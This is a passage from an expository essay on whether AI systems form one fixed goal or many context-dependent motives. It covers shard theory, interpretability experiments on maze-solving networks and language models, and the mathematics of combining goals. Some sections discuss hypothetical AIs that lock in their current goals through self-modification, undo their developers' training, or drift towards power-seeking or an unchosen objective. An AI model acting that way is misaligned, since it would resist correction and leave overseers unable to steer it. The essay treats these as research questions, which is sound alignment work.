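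Nostalgebraist's main evidence is that humans became far more capable than other apes without acquiring a fixed final goal, and that they often welcome changes in what they care about. A child who loves spaceships at eight may study astronautical engineering at eighteen and be absorbed in theoretical physics at thirty. A wrapper-mind with the same history would use the thirty-year-old's abilities to serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It might come to see that the idea was confused, but this would give it no reason to change its goal.

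The thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder explains why a mind that already had a fixed goal would protect it, but not how the mind came to have that goal.

It would also be hard to build a wrapper-mind deliberately. Suppose a programmer writes a fixed utility function that counts paperclips. If the function scores what the AI's cameras show, the AI loses utility whenever it looks away from its paperclips, even to make more. If it scores the AI's internal estimate of how many paperclips exist, the programmer has to know how a future superintelligence will represent paperclips, and the function may stop working when the AI finds a better way to represent the world. The practical alternative is to have the AI learn from examples what counts as success, but then more learning could change its goal.

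Defenders of the usual picture can fairly answer part of this argument by pointing out that a wrapper-mind's goal can be as complicated as human values. Caring about many things therefore doesn't by itself set people apart from wrapper-minds. The distinction depends on whether the goal can change as the mind learns. Humans show that a mind can be generally intelligent without a wrapper, but they are only one species and can't rewrite their own brains. An AI might start out without a wrapper and later acquire one. Pope and Rob Bensinger, among others, disagree about how mixed motives would settle.

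### Goal realism and goal reductionism

A wrapper-mind has a goal that is separate from the abilities that serve it. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use "goal realism" for the belief that an AI has an underlying goal of this kind, which explains what it does. A goal reductionist thinks instead that the AI has learned many tendencies, each active in some contexts, and that "goal" is our shorthand for a pattern in the resulting behaviour. If the AI describes itself as having goals, the reductionist treats that as another interpretation of its behaviour.

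Belrose and Pope count Dennett among the philosophers who favour some form of reductionism. But Dennett thought that whether the intentional stance works is an objective fact, so a reductionist of this kind can't simply decide that a dangerous AI has no goals. If we can predict what the AI does by treating it as wanting to escape, then it wants to escape in the only sense Dennett thought there was.

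The first argument for reductionism is that a separate "goal slot" makes a mind less efficient. A mind with such a slot has to be ready to pursue whatever goal someone puts there, so it must learn things that are useless for its present goal and can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained parts. A critic in the discussion of the essay replied that evolution also shaped whole organisms, and they still ended up with distinct organs. This seems right, but an organism can have distinct organs without having a separate part for its goal.

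They also argue that even an AI with an explicit inner objective might not pursue it in any recognisable way. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for surgical plans, estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the one with the lowest estimate. If it considers a vast number of plans, it will choose one that exploits a flaw in the estimates, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It won't choose one that involves blackmailing the hospital's administrators into cancelling all future surgery.

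The example shows that "avoid lawsuits" would be a misleading name for what the system pursues. But the inner objective may still matter, because the estimates explain why the patient is still waiting for an operation, and an engineer who wanted to fix the problem would look at them first.

Another argument concerns a frog that snaps at flies. If nearly every small black dot near the frog is a fly, then a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots will eat equally well, and natural selection can't favour one over the other. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think it is a mistake to suppose that the frog has a precise inner aim. In their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behave appropriately in the situations they are likely to meet, and the same is true of AI training.

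But people worry about AI partly because it will meet unlikely situations. A frog in a laboratory full of black pellets would show which description was more useful. A realist needn't believe that the frog's aim is perfectly precise, only that something inside the frog determines whether it snaps at the pellets.

In a footnote, they add that a goal can't change without a change in what the agent would do in some possible situation. They take this as a sign that behaviour is more fundamental than goals, but a realist, who thinks goals cause behaviour, would expect the same thing. You can't change the pins in a lock without changing which keys would open it, but this doesn't make the keys more fundamental than the pins.

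The dispute matters because of a common argument for expecting AIs to have bad goals. The argument is that very many goals would lead an AI to do well in training and its developers intended few of them, so training will probably produce an unintended one. Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never learn anything general. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, yet the network correctly answered problems it had not seen.

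Critics replied that a better version of the argument gives simpler goals more weight, because training favours simple functions. This version explains why the network learned to add, and it still allows for unintended goals when they are simple. The tennis robot is an example, because going to the net is no more complicated than going to the ball. But nobody can yet list the goals a large network might learn and say how simple each would be for it, so this version doesn't give a clear probability either way.

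### A search with a replaceable target

John Wentworth, who argued that agents have a reason to close the gaps in their preferences, also gives a reason to expect something like a goal slot. People can work out a plan for almost any task, an ability Wentworth calls general-purpose search. He thinks it depends on methods that work for many goals in the same environment. If your time is scarce, for example, it makes sense to check your calendar for free time first, whether you are planning to go shopping or see the dentist.

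Search also works by breaking a problem into smaller ones. To drive from London to Edinburgh, you might first find a route from London to York and then one from York to Edinburgh. A search that accepts any destination can find both routes, so one mechanism with a replaceable target can replace many specialised ones. Training tends to favour compact solutions like this. When a solution needs exact values for only a few of a network's weights, the rest can vary freely. Far more settings of the weights then produce that solution, so training is more likely to find one.

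This argument gives good reason to expect capable networks to contain a planner that can take different targets, but little reason to expect one target to stay there permanently. The driver looks for a route to York, then one to Edinburgh, and after lunch may look for a hotel. Something other than the planner has to supply these targets, and nothing in the argument rules out a collection of shards.

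Belrose and Pope's side of the debate doubts that anyone has defined "search" clearly enough to say that training favours it. Wentworth accepts that no rigorous definition exists yet, and he tentatively doubts that present network designs favour this kind of internal search. He thinks the reductionist picture is probably mostly true of language models and false of people. He compares that picture to behaviourism, which tried to explain behaviour without referring to anything in the mind and which most psychologists have abandoned.

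One of the essay's two authors replied that behaviourism is much more plausible for AI, because training algorithms directly make some actions more likely and others less. The formula for changing the weights does work this way, but a network could become better at choosing the rewarded actions by developing something inside it that works like a goal. Researchers have to examine the inside of the network to find out whether that happens.

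### A network that went for the cheese, sometimes

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is still one of the clearest attempts to test this view. It studied a network of 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

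In a sample of about 5,000 mazes, the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner at a fork. Always guessing "cheese" would have predicted its choice correctly 71.4 per cent of the time. A prediction based on three distances was correct 82.4 per cent of the time, which removed more than a third of the errors. The distances were from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. Even after allowing for the length of the path, the network was more likely to choose cheese that was closer in a straight line.

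"It wants the cheese" was already a useful description of the network by Dennett's standard. "It wants the cheese when the cheese is near, and otherwise often the corner" was a better one, as shard theory would lead us to expect, but it still failed to predict more than one choice in six.

The researchers then looked for the cheese motive inside the network. About halfway through, the network's activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Eleven of them had high values at the location of the cheese. To check whether the network used these channels, they replaced the values in them with values from a different maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the preferred move changed in only 11 per cent.

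They could also redirect the network by setting just one of 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, to a high value. The network then often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding spot. But spots far from the route to the top right were harder to target, and changing all 11 channels helped only slightly. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

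This is some evidence for realism. If "goal" were only a label for a pattern in behaviour, it would be surprising if changing a few numbers inside the network changed where it went. But the channels record where the cheese is, so changing them seems closer to changing a belief than a desire. If you convince a dog that its biscuit is behind the sofa, it will go there, but it wants the biscuit as much as before. An edit would be stronger evidence for realism if it made the network indifferent to cheese it could still locate, or made it seek something else.

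The mix of motives also depended on how narrow the training was. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points to a similar experiment with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed this. So a second motive may be easy to remove once developers know about it, though in a large system they may not know where to look.

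### Looking for goals inside language models

The maze network was small and trained only to find cheese, whereas a language model learns from an enormous range of text and can take on a new task in each conversation. When Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a maze to solve, it was often drawn to a useless key. They guess that this comes from the role of keys in games. If they are right, it would be a good example of a context-dependent motive.

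They also tried to read the model's plans from its internal activity. They trained a decoder on 3,000 runs to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use its earlier guesses to work out the later ones. The decoder got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time just before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5 per cent just after. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Using activity from before the reasoning, the best decoder predicted five moves in a row 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

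The model therefore seems to have at least a rough plan before it starts to reason. As it reasons, information about the next move becomes easier to read, while the accuracy of the decoded map falls from 75 to 60 per cent. If the model has a goal slot, its contents may be easier to find at some times than others.

In a follow-up paper, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the information they could read from the model's activity determined its actions. They gave the same model a nine-by-nine maze in which it had to fetch a key and unlock a door, and recorded 3,194 decisions. From its moves, they estimated how much it valued each position. These estimates predicted its moves in unfamiliar positions only 29.2 per cent of the time using activity from before it reasoned, and 45.2 per cent using activity from afterwards. These low rates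 count against the idea that the model ranks positions and moves to the best one nearby. But the method assumed a particularly simple link between activity and value, which may partly explain the result.

They also interrupted the model as it reasoned and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average, and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. For a smaller set of decisions, they also asked it about its surroundings. Only 14 of 682 changes in its preferred move coincided with a change in whether its answers were right, so most of the changes did not happen because it had corrected a mistake about the maze. In three cases it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall.

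Changing the text of the reasoning had a large effect. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model part of its reasoning from a different decision, it assigned 60 to 67 per cent probability to the move that matched that reasoning, and only 13 to 17 per cent to its original move. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice always switched its preference when it had given less than 70 per cent probability to the move it would eventually make. When that probability was 95 per cent or more, the sentence still switched its preference in 62.5 per cent of cases.

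Changing the model's internal activity was much less effective. The researchers chose a place where they could easily read how settled the model was on a move, and added a pattern associated with a different move. This produced the intended move in 3.6 per cent of cases, as often as adding a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activity over the last dozen words or word fragments of reasoning with activity from another decision worked in 20.8 per cent of cases.

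These results fit reductionism fairly well, since the researchers could read a lot from the model's activity but found no small part of it that controlled what the model did. They don't rule out realism. The edits targeted the next move rather than the goal of reaching the square, and a different edit might have worked. The instruction to reach the square also stayed in the prompt, so the model could have taken its goal from there at every step.

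Evidence from larger models suggests that some internal patterns influence choices. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Patterns associated with concepts such as fear, calm and desperation appear to affect the model's outputs and decisions, according to *Anthropic finds emotion patterns shape Claude's behaviour* (Tarre, 2026), though this doesn't show that the model feels anything. An emotion isn't a goal, but in people fear can change which goals get attention, much as a shard would. Still, a mind with a single final goal could also have something like fear if caution at the right moments helped it reach that goal.

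It is also unclear whether these motives belong to the network or to the character it plays. Anthropic's *persona selection model* explains an AI assistant's behaviour largely by this character, which developers refine in the later stages of training. Anthropic is confident that this is an important part of the explanation, but less sure that it is complete. The later training might also give the network goals beyond writing plausible text, and agency separate from any character. If the motives belong only to the character, a prompt that changes the character should also change the motives, including any stated preferences. A motive that influenced behaviour across every character, even those it didn't fit, would be a reason to think that the network itself had a goal.

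## The view that mixed goals merge into one as minds grow more capable

Nostalgebraist accepted that a mind with a fixed goal would protect it, but asked how a mind would come to have one. One possible answer is that a mind starts with many conflicting goals, as an animal does, and gradually settles on a single ranking because the conflicts are wasteful. People who hold this view can accept nearly everything biologists say about animals and shard theorists say about newly trained networks, but they deny that the mixture of goals will last once a mind can examine and change itself.

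### A werewolf at full moon

Rob Bensinger, who defends this view, compares a mind whose goals change over time to a group of agents fighting over the same resources. In his example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and the werewolf wants very different things. Once Alice is strong enough, she will want to chain the werewolf up, cure herself, or brainwash it into sharing her goals. The two might also agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise. Bensinger thinks both would tend to prefer this to a future in which Alice keeps turning a switch on and the werewolf keeps turning it off.

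Suppose they share an income of 100 pounds a month. If they fight, Alice buys chains, the werewolf wrecks the furniture, and each ends up with 40 pounds' worth of what it wants. The other 20 pounds are wasted. Any agreement that gives Alice between 40 and 60 pounds, and the werewolf the rest, leaves both at least as well off as fighting. If Alice then finds a cheap, very strong chain, a fight would leave her with 95 pounds' worth and the werewolf with 1. The werewolf could now get at most 5 pounds from an agreement, and might have to accept 1. Bargaining can therefore end a conflict without preserving much of what the weaker side wanted.

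The comparison fits simpler motives less well. Alice and the werewolf can presumably both foresee the next full moon and make promises about it, but a rat's sudden taste for salt can't foresee or promise anything. Some other part of a mind might still plan around such a motive, as a dieter does by keeping cake out of the house, but that is closer to one part winning control than to a bargain.

The argument also depends on how much a mind loses when its goals conflict. Someone who likes walking on dry days and reading on wet ones has two motives that rarely compete, and would gain almost nothing by merging them.

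### Rewriting a mind for stability

An agent that can edit its own goals might make them stable even if they are unstable now. Gandhi refused the pill because he already had a settled goal, but Bensinger argues that an agent can want stability without one. At any given moment, it will want its present goal to keep guiding it, even if that goal differs from one moment to the next. Whatever goal it has when it gains the power to edit itself could therefore become permanent.

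This helps explain where a fixed goal could come from. But the werewolf would presumably rather have one night a month than none, so it would prefer the present arrangement to making Alice's goals permanent. The argument works best if whoever gets the power first can use it before anyone else does. It also assumes that the agent minds the prospect of its goals changing, and people often don't.

Editing a goal may be difficult too. Like the holists, *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that no single part of a human mind contains a value such as friendship. Someone who runs into an old friend may feel warmth, but it can fade without reviving their habit of spending time together, because the feeling was only part of the friendship. *Ah Motiva 2* leaves open whether a more coherent mind would keep its values separate from the rest of its workings. If it wouldn't, an AI might struggle to find the motive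 it wanted to remove, though further training might still change that motive.

An AI could also leave itself unchanged and build a different AI. In the discussion of nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), Vladimir Nesov argued that AIs with mixed goals would either become wrapper-minds or build them, because wrapper-minds are best at achieving goals and anything else would waste most of the universe's resources. Building one requires only the ability to design a successor. But the AI would still have to decide what the successor's goals should be, and it can't do that without settling the conflicts among its own goals or letting one part of itself settle them.

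Turner asked in the same discussion what the pressure towards a single goal was supposed to be and where it came from. As far as Turner knew, nobody had seen training produce a network with one goal that was active in every situation. The lack of examples in 2022 is weak evidence about AIs that can redesign themselves, since no such AIs existed then. It does suggest that if goals merge, the AI's own choices are a more likely cause than ordinary training.

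### From many rules to a few principles

Reflection could merge goals even without conflict between them. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to see its values as special cases of something simpler and broader, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Someone begins with ordinary moral intuitions about lying, stealing and so on, looks for what they have in common, and ends up caring mainly about everyone's welfare.

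In Ngo's account, the agent has to balance simplicity against "conservatism", its tendency to keep its existing values. The new principle can change the old values a great deal. A person who valued honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only as a means, and start lying whenever it is useful. Ngo thinks discussions of shard theory tend to miss this possibility, in which some shards form a coalition that leaves others with almost no power.

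Ngo expects that early in training, advanced AIs will have some values that people approve of, such as obedience and honesty, and some that people reward by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy. Extreme behaviour would conflict with many of these values, so the AI should behave acceptably at first. The danger is that it then finds a simpler value behind them. Curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources might become a desire for power over the world. But obedience and human morality might also become a desire to do what people would have wanted in ideal circumstances. Ngo thinks it would be hard to predict which of these will happen.

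One commenter objected that an agent has no reason to make the change. Someone who cares about three friends won't start caring about cellists in general after learning that all three play the cello. At most, the commenter thought, the agent would use the simpler value as a shortcut and occasionally check that it still served the original ones. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to settle hard cases. They may not determine what counts as lying, or what to do when honesty conflicts with kindness, and a highly capable mind will probably try to correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense.

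That is a good reason to expect the agent to do something about its values, but another commenter pointed out that it could just add exceptions. It might decide that kindness beats honesty when a friend asks about a haircut, but not when the friend asks about a lump. The commenter noted that experts' rules tend to become more detailed and gain exceptions as the experts become more skilled. So greater ability could make a mind's values more complicated.

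Ngo accepts that the theory is very speculative, and that people systematise their morals far more than their taste in food. He suspects that AIs will systematise their values less than people do, because human brains are more limited in size and in how much data they learn from, and so need simplicity more. This makes him doubt that an AI would end up wanting something as alien as paperclips. Even an AI about as conservative as a human would hesitate to let its values change that much.

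Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls "value concretization". An AI that values resources in general might come to value only money if its later training offers no other resource. Concretization could also eliminate values that don't fit a new principle. If an AI has merged nine of its ten values into one, dropping the tenth would simplify its values considerably, because the tenth accounts for much of the remaining complexity.

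### A complicated ranking that nobody planned

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI to resolve the conflicts among its goals, but they don't expect the result to be simple. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that an AI will use its current preferences to decide what to prefer in future. People who learn what natural selection favoured don't devote their lives to donating sperm or eggs, because they would rather love a few children. Similarly, an AI that understood exactly what its developers had wanted would have no reason to adopt those goals unless it already cared about doing so.

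Reflection might even remove goals that people would like an AI to keep. Humans value curiosity for its own sake, but an AI might regard it as a crude urge that it could replace by calculating how useful new information would be. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* warns that an AI could undo its developers' progress in an afternoon if it decided it preferred other goals.

Accidents could affect which preferences survive. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their personal philosophy to a thought they had on a particular day at about the age of six, and who aren't sure they would have had the same thought later. They expect a self-modifying AI to end up in "reflective equilibrium", a state where its core preferences hardly change any more. An AI that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would see that wanting them leads to more of them, so by its own standards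 it would have nothing to fix.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, for the sake of argument, an AI with millions or billions of preferences, including one that free people get what they want. They doubt that it would spend even a billionth of the universe's resources on satisfying that preference, because its preferences would alter one another. People who want to preserve nature, for example, might also want to give an anaesthetic to animals that larvae are eating alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them in some ways.

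On this view, an AI's final goal will be single and fixed but not simple. In Yudkowsky's story of the paperclip maximiser, researchers may only be trying to teach an AI to obey orders safely, not to run a paperclip factory. Parts of the AI modify themselves, and the system eventually settles into maximising a function that nobody chose. A tiny molecular structure shaped roughly like a paperclip happens to be the most efficient way to satisfy that function.

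All this assumes that the AI has great power over its own mind, and that its current preferences agree well enough to guide the changes. If they conflict, they may also imply different ways of resolving the conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how people can come to value a means for its own sake. Someone who drives to the same shop a hundred times may grow fond of the drive, and miss it after moving away. If an AI's instrumental goals turned into final goals like this, it could acquire new ones as fast as reflection removed the old, and its goals might not become stable. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a capable AI would notice this and prevent it, but the AI would do so only if it objected to the new goals.

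Their pessimism doesn't depend entirely on goals merging, however. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith restates their worry as one about a "complex tangle of strange, inhuman drives" that earns high reward in training but leads to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. Such drives could lead to catastrophe without ever merging into a single ranking.

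### Motives that survive negotiation

Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, also expects motives to negotiate, but thinks most of them will survive. He imagines someone with common-sense values, such as being kind and not stealing, who has to choose a charity. These values don't help much, so the person considers utilitarianism, which does. But utilitarianism also has implications for questions the person's values already cover, such as stealing. The person therefore looks for cases where it conflicts with those values, then revises it, restricts it to questions like the choice of charity, or rejects it. Pope thinks moral philosophy is roughly this process, and that any system capable of learning values would probably do something similar.

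In Ngo's example, by contrast, utilitarianism takes over and honesty becomes only a means to utilitarian ends. Pope's outcome requires the old values to keep enough influence to limit the new one while the mind changes. This seems plausible if the change happens gradually, through ordinary thought, but less so if one part of an AI can rewrite the rest within hours.

Pope agrees that sufficiently rational motives would combine into a joint policy that a utility function could describe. But he expects this function to reflect a compromise among all of a mind's values, not one narrow thing the mind "really" wants. So he and Yudkowsky could agree that a mature AI would have one complicated ranking and still disagree about how much of the original mixture that ranking would preserve. Pope also thinks an AI's values could overlap usefully with human values, so a small mismatch needn't be disastrous.

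Interstice, a commenter on nostalgebraist's essay, compared these descriptions to two ways of doing physics. A physicist can work out a ball's path by following the forces on it from moment to moment, or by finding the path that minimises a quantity called the action, and both methods give the same answer. Similarly, a civilisation of human-like minds that bargained efficiently might behave just like some wrapper-mind, although none of its members was one. Interstice still thought that building the wrapper-mind directly would be more dangerous, because a small error in its utility function could destroy everything of value, whereas the bargainers might reach a good result despite small errors in their design.

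### Committees that merge

Wentworth has defended both sides of this question. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he argued that an agent can avoid being a money pump without having a single utility function. For example, a two-member committee might have to agree unanimously to any change of pizza. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. They will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for a pizza with both, but they will never swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. No series of trades can leave them worse off, because each member vetoes any trade that is worse by that member's standards.

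Wentworth argued that a committee like this can represent any preferences that don't form a cycle, provided there are finitely many options. It can also represent preferences that depend on history. For example, a financial market may accept an offer and later refuse it at the same prices, because different traders now hold the wealth. Human choices also seem to depend on history, so Wentworth guessed that people behave approximately like committees in most situations.

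Soares later persuaded him that he had left out contracts, such as the one over pizza toppings in which each side gave up a veto. Members can also compensate one another afterwards. Suppose a market has two traders, Ann and Ben. In one deal, Ann would lose a pepper and Ben would gain two mushrooms. In another, Ann would gain three peppers and Ben would lose two mushrooms. Each would veto the deal that left them worse off, but if they accepted both and Ann then gave Ben a pepper, both would gain.

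*Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and Lorell, concludes that committees tend to merge for this reason. If so, the members may not have to arrange the merger themselves, since a designer, evolution or gradient descent could adjust their preferences beforehand. This makes the power to self-modify less important, but the gains still have to be large enough to affect whatever adjusts the preferences. The members would probably also need to agree on how to respond to new information, because a fixed ranking could become a bad deal once they learned which offers were coming.

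Wentworth argued to Soares that the pancreas and the thalamus, a part of the brain, won't start bargaining over the body's supply of chemical energy. Soares agreed, but thought organs and intelligent agents should be expected to differ in this way. Wentworth still bet that a committee describes most people better than a single utility function does. Both could be right, since some human motives can take part in planning and others work more like glands. How far an AI's motives merge may depend on which kind it has.

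### Coalitions that stay coalitions

Ngo has since proposed a theory he calls "coalitional agency", in which an agent consists of parts that cooperate and compete, and which may have parts of their own. He argues that such parts might not want to merge into one utility function, because the merged agent would have no way to value fairness between them. In his example, two people each want as much cake as possible, and each extra cake is worth as much to them as the last. The standard way to merge their goals, which a theorem by John Harsanyi supports, is to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. If there are ten cakes and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, giving all ten to the first person scores 6 and giving each person five scores 5, so the first person gets everything. If the weights are equal, every division scores the same, and a tiny bribe could decide who gets the cakes.

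A commenter replied that two such people should be happy for the cakes to go to whoever is cheaper to supply, as long as each has an equal chance of being that person. Ngo answered that this would encourage both to lie about the costs beforehand and give the loser a reason to break the agreement afterwards. He thinks the parts of an agent would do better to agree on a decision procedure in which nobody gains by lying. Children use a procedure of this kind when one cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. In a mind, the parts might bid for the right to carry out a plan and vote on which values to judge it by.

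Ngo describes the theory as tentative. It is most convincing if the parts of a mind can't check what the others want or bind one another permanently. An AI that could inspect and rewrite its own parts might be able to do both, which would make a complete merger easier.

In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo also questions whether a capable agent needs to rank every outcome. He suggests that a goal is more like a model of how the agent wants the world to be, whose parts may conflict, with most conflicts resolved locally. An architect who envisions a great cathedral may know which changes would bring a building closer to that vision, but be unable to score every other possible cathedral or say what risk of failure would be worth taking for a better one. Someone who expects goals to merge would point out that the architect has to choose if there is only enough money left for the spire or the stained glass.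 A series of such choices might follow a hidden ranking, or the architect might be making up each answer as the problem arises.

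## Can many goals be written as one function?

Whether conflicting goals can be combined into one function is partly a mathematical question, and much of it has now been answered. Learning whether an architect's choices between spires and stained glass follow a hidden ranking would still require studying the architect. The mathematical answer depends on what counts as one function. A weighted sum of the goals is much more restrictive than a single number calculated in some other way, and a number that depends only on the present moment is more restrictive than one that depends on everything that has happened so far.

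### Is one reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. The reward is a scalar, meaning one number at each moment that measures progress towards a goal. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember the places and perhaps mislead other squirrels about them. They thought the choice of reward might not matter much, because even an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects might end up studying the tides and founding a company to collect pebbles.

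*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) deals only briefly with conflicting goals. It says that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and it treats learning with several separate objectives as a special case of the general problem. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one item. They also argued that weighted combinations miss some good compromises, and that no single signal could combine an animal's rewards because, for instance, pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days.

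An agent with several separate goals still needs a rule for choosing between them when they conflict, so the mathematical part of the dispute is about which rules a single number can express.

Keeping goals separate can also have practical advantages. Suppose a delivery robot has learned how much time and how much electricity each route takes. If the price of electricity doubles, it can work out the new best route immediately. A robot that had learned only a combined score for each route would have to relearn the scores. Vamplew and colleagues are right that this is an advantage, but a weighted sum could still describe the first robot's choices both before and after the price change. An agent can therefore have separate goals internally while a single function describes what it does.

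### What a weighted sum leaves out

Suppose someone wants both company and rest on Saturday. An all-day party scores 10 for company and 0 for rest, or (10, 0). A day in bed scores (0, 10). Lunch with a friend followed by a nap scores (4, 4).

If the weight on company is *w* and the weight on rest is 1 − *w*, with neither below zero, the party scores 10*w*, the day in bed scores 10(1 − *w*), and lunch scores 4 whatever the weights are. At least one of the weights must be a half or more, so either the party or the day in bed always scores at least 5. Lunch therefore never has the highest weighted sum, even though neither of the other options is better than lunch for both goals. If lunch scored (6, 6), it would score highest under equal weights.

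A different rule is to choose the option whose lower score is highest. Like a weighted sum, this rule gives each option a single number. The party gets 0, the day in bed gets 0 and lunch gets 4, so the rule chooses lunch. Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right about the limits of weighted sums, the method Silver and colleagues mentioned, but these limits don't apply to every way of combining scores into a single number.

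They make a similar argument about the brain. They write that it may have something like a common currency, but that the exchange rates change with context, because food is worth more to a hungry animal. A sum with fixed weights can't represent this change, but a function can if it takes the state of the body as one of its inputs, as homeostatic reward does.

### Harsanyi's reason for adding

The main reason to insist on a weighted sum when other rules are available involves risk. Suppose the person tosses a coin, then goes to the party if it lands heads and stays in bed if it lands tails. If we can average the scores as expected utility requires, the toss is worth 5 for company and 5 for rest, which is better than lunch for both goals. But the lower score will be 0 whichever way the coin lands, so someone who judges each outcome by its lower score will choose lunch.

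The person could instead average the scores first and then take the lower one. The toss now scores 5 and beats lunch. But the party and the day in bed still score 0 each, so the person is indifferent between them but prefers a coin toss between them to either one. That violates independence, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

The economist John Harsanyi proved that only weighted sums avoid both kinds of trouble. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the theorem in the following form. Suppose that each goal's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so do the combined preferences. Suppose also that the combination is indifferent between two prospects whenever every goal is. Then the combined value of any prospect *p* is

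V(*p*) = *c* + Σ *w*ᵢ Vᵢ(*p*)

where Vᵢ is the value of the prospect for goal *i*, and the weights *w*ᵢ and the constant *c* are the same in every situation.

The theorem does not determine the weights, which can even be negative. Pitis deliberately allows this, in case a party is a sociopath whose wishes ought to count against an option. A stronger condition makes all the weights positive. It requires the combination to rank one option above another whenever the first is better for one party and no worse for the others.

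The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about probabilities, but people often disagree. Two business partners might both want to sign a contract, one because she expects prices to rise and the other because he expects them to fall, yet signing might lower the weighted sum of their utilities under any one forecast. This may matter less for goals within a single mind, since they presumably depend on mostly the same beliefs.

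Ngo's complaint that a sum cannot value fairness between the parts of an agent is in effect an objection to the theorem's assumptions. Anyone who thinks lunch is the best choice has to give up one of those assumptions. For a person who wants company and rest, giving one up is not obviously a mistake.

### Absolute priorities

Some goals seem to come strictly before others. An airline might claim to always choose the safest aircraft and to consider comfort only when two aircraft are equally safe. Such a ranking is called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

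A lexicographic ranking is complete and has no cycles. But if safety can take any value in a continuous range, no function that gives each aircraft a real number can represent the ranking. Suppose one could. At each level of safety, a comfortable aircraft would get a higher number than an uncomfortable one, leaving a gap between the two. The gaps for different levels couldn't overlap, because even the least comfortable aircraft at a higher level would rank above the most comfortable one at a lower level. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of safety would have a fraction of its own. But there are only as many fractions as whole numbers, and a continuous range has more levels than that.

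A lexicographic ranking is the one case where Vamplew and colleagues are right that no single number of any kind can capture an agent's goals. The ranking covers all the agent's choices, but no utility function can represent it.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. If inspectors grade safety in whole numbers from 0 to 10 and comfort from 0 to 99, then 100 × safety + comfort ranks the aircraft correctly. But the formula fails when outcomes are uncertain. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a point of safety lowers the expected score by only 0.1, so an airline using the formula would accept that risk for one extra point of comfort. An airline that gives safety absolute priority would refuse any such trade, however small the risk, and would therefore violate continuity, the axiom that money pumps support least.

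Few real priorities seem to be this strict. Someone who put safety absolutely first would never drive to a restaurant if they could eat at home.

### Drives that discount the future differently

Pain and hunger differ in how quickly they need attention, which creates a problem for a single reward. Suppose an animal has two drives, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.5 for drive 1 and by 0.9 for drive 2. In two steps, the animal must choose between one unit of reward for drive 1 and half a unit for drive 2.

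Two steps beforehand, the first option is worth 1 × 0.5² = 0.25 and the second is worth 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405, so the animal plans to satisfy drive 2. One step later, the values are 0.5 and 0.45, so the first option is slightly ahead. When the time comes to act, they are 1 and 0.5. The plan has reversed, although neither drive has changed and the animal has learned nothing new. Keramati and Gutkin's theory avoids this because it combines the drives first and then applies the same discount to all of them.

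Pitis describes a more painful case, the "Procrastinator's Peril". Each day, an agent can work or play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 and its future value halves with each day of delay, while work gives 0.3 and keeps nine tenths of its value. Adding up the two kinds of reward gives these totals:

- Play every day: 1.00
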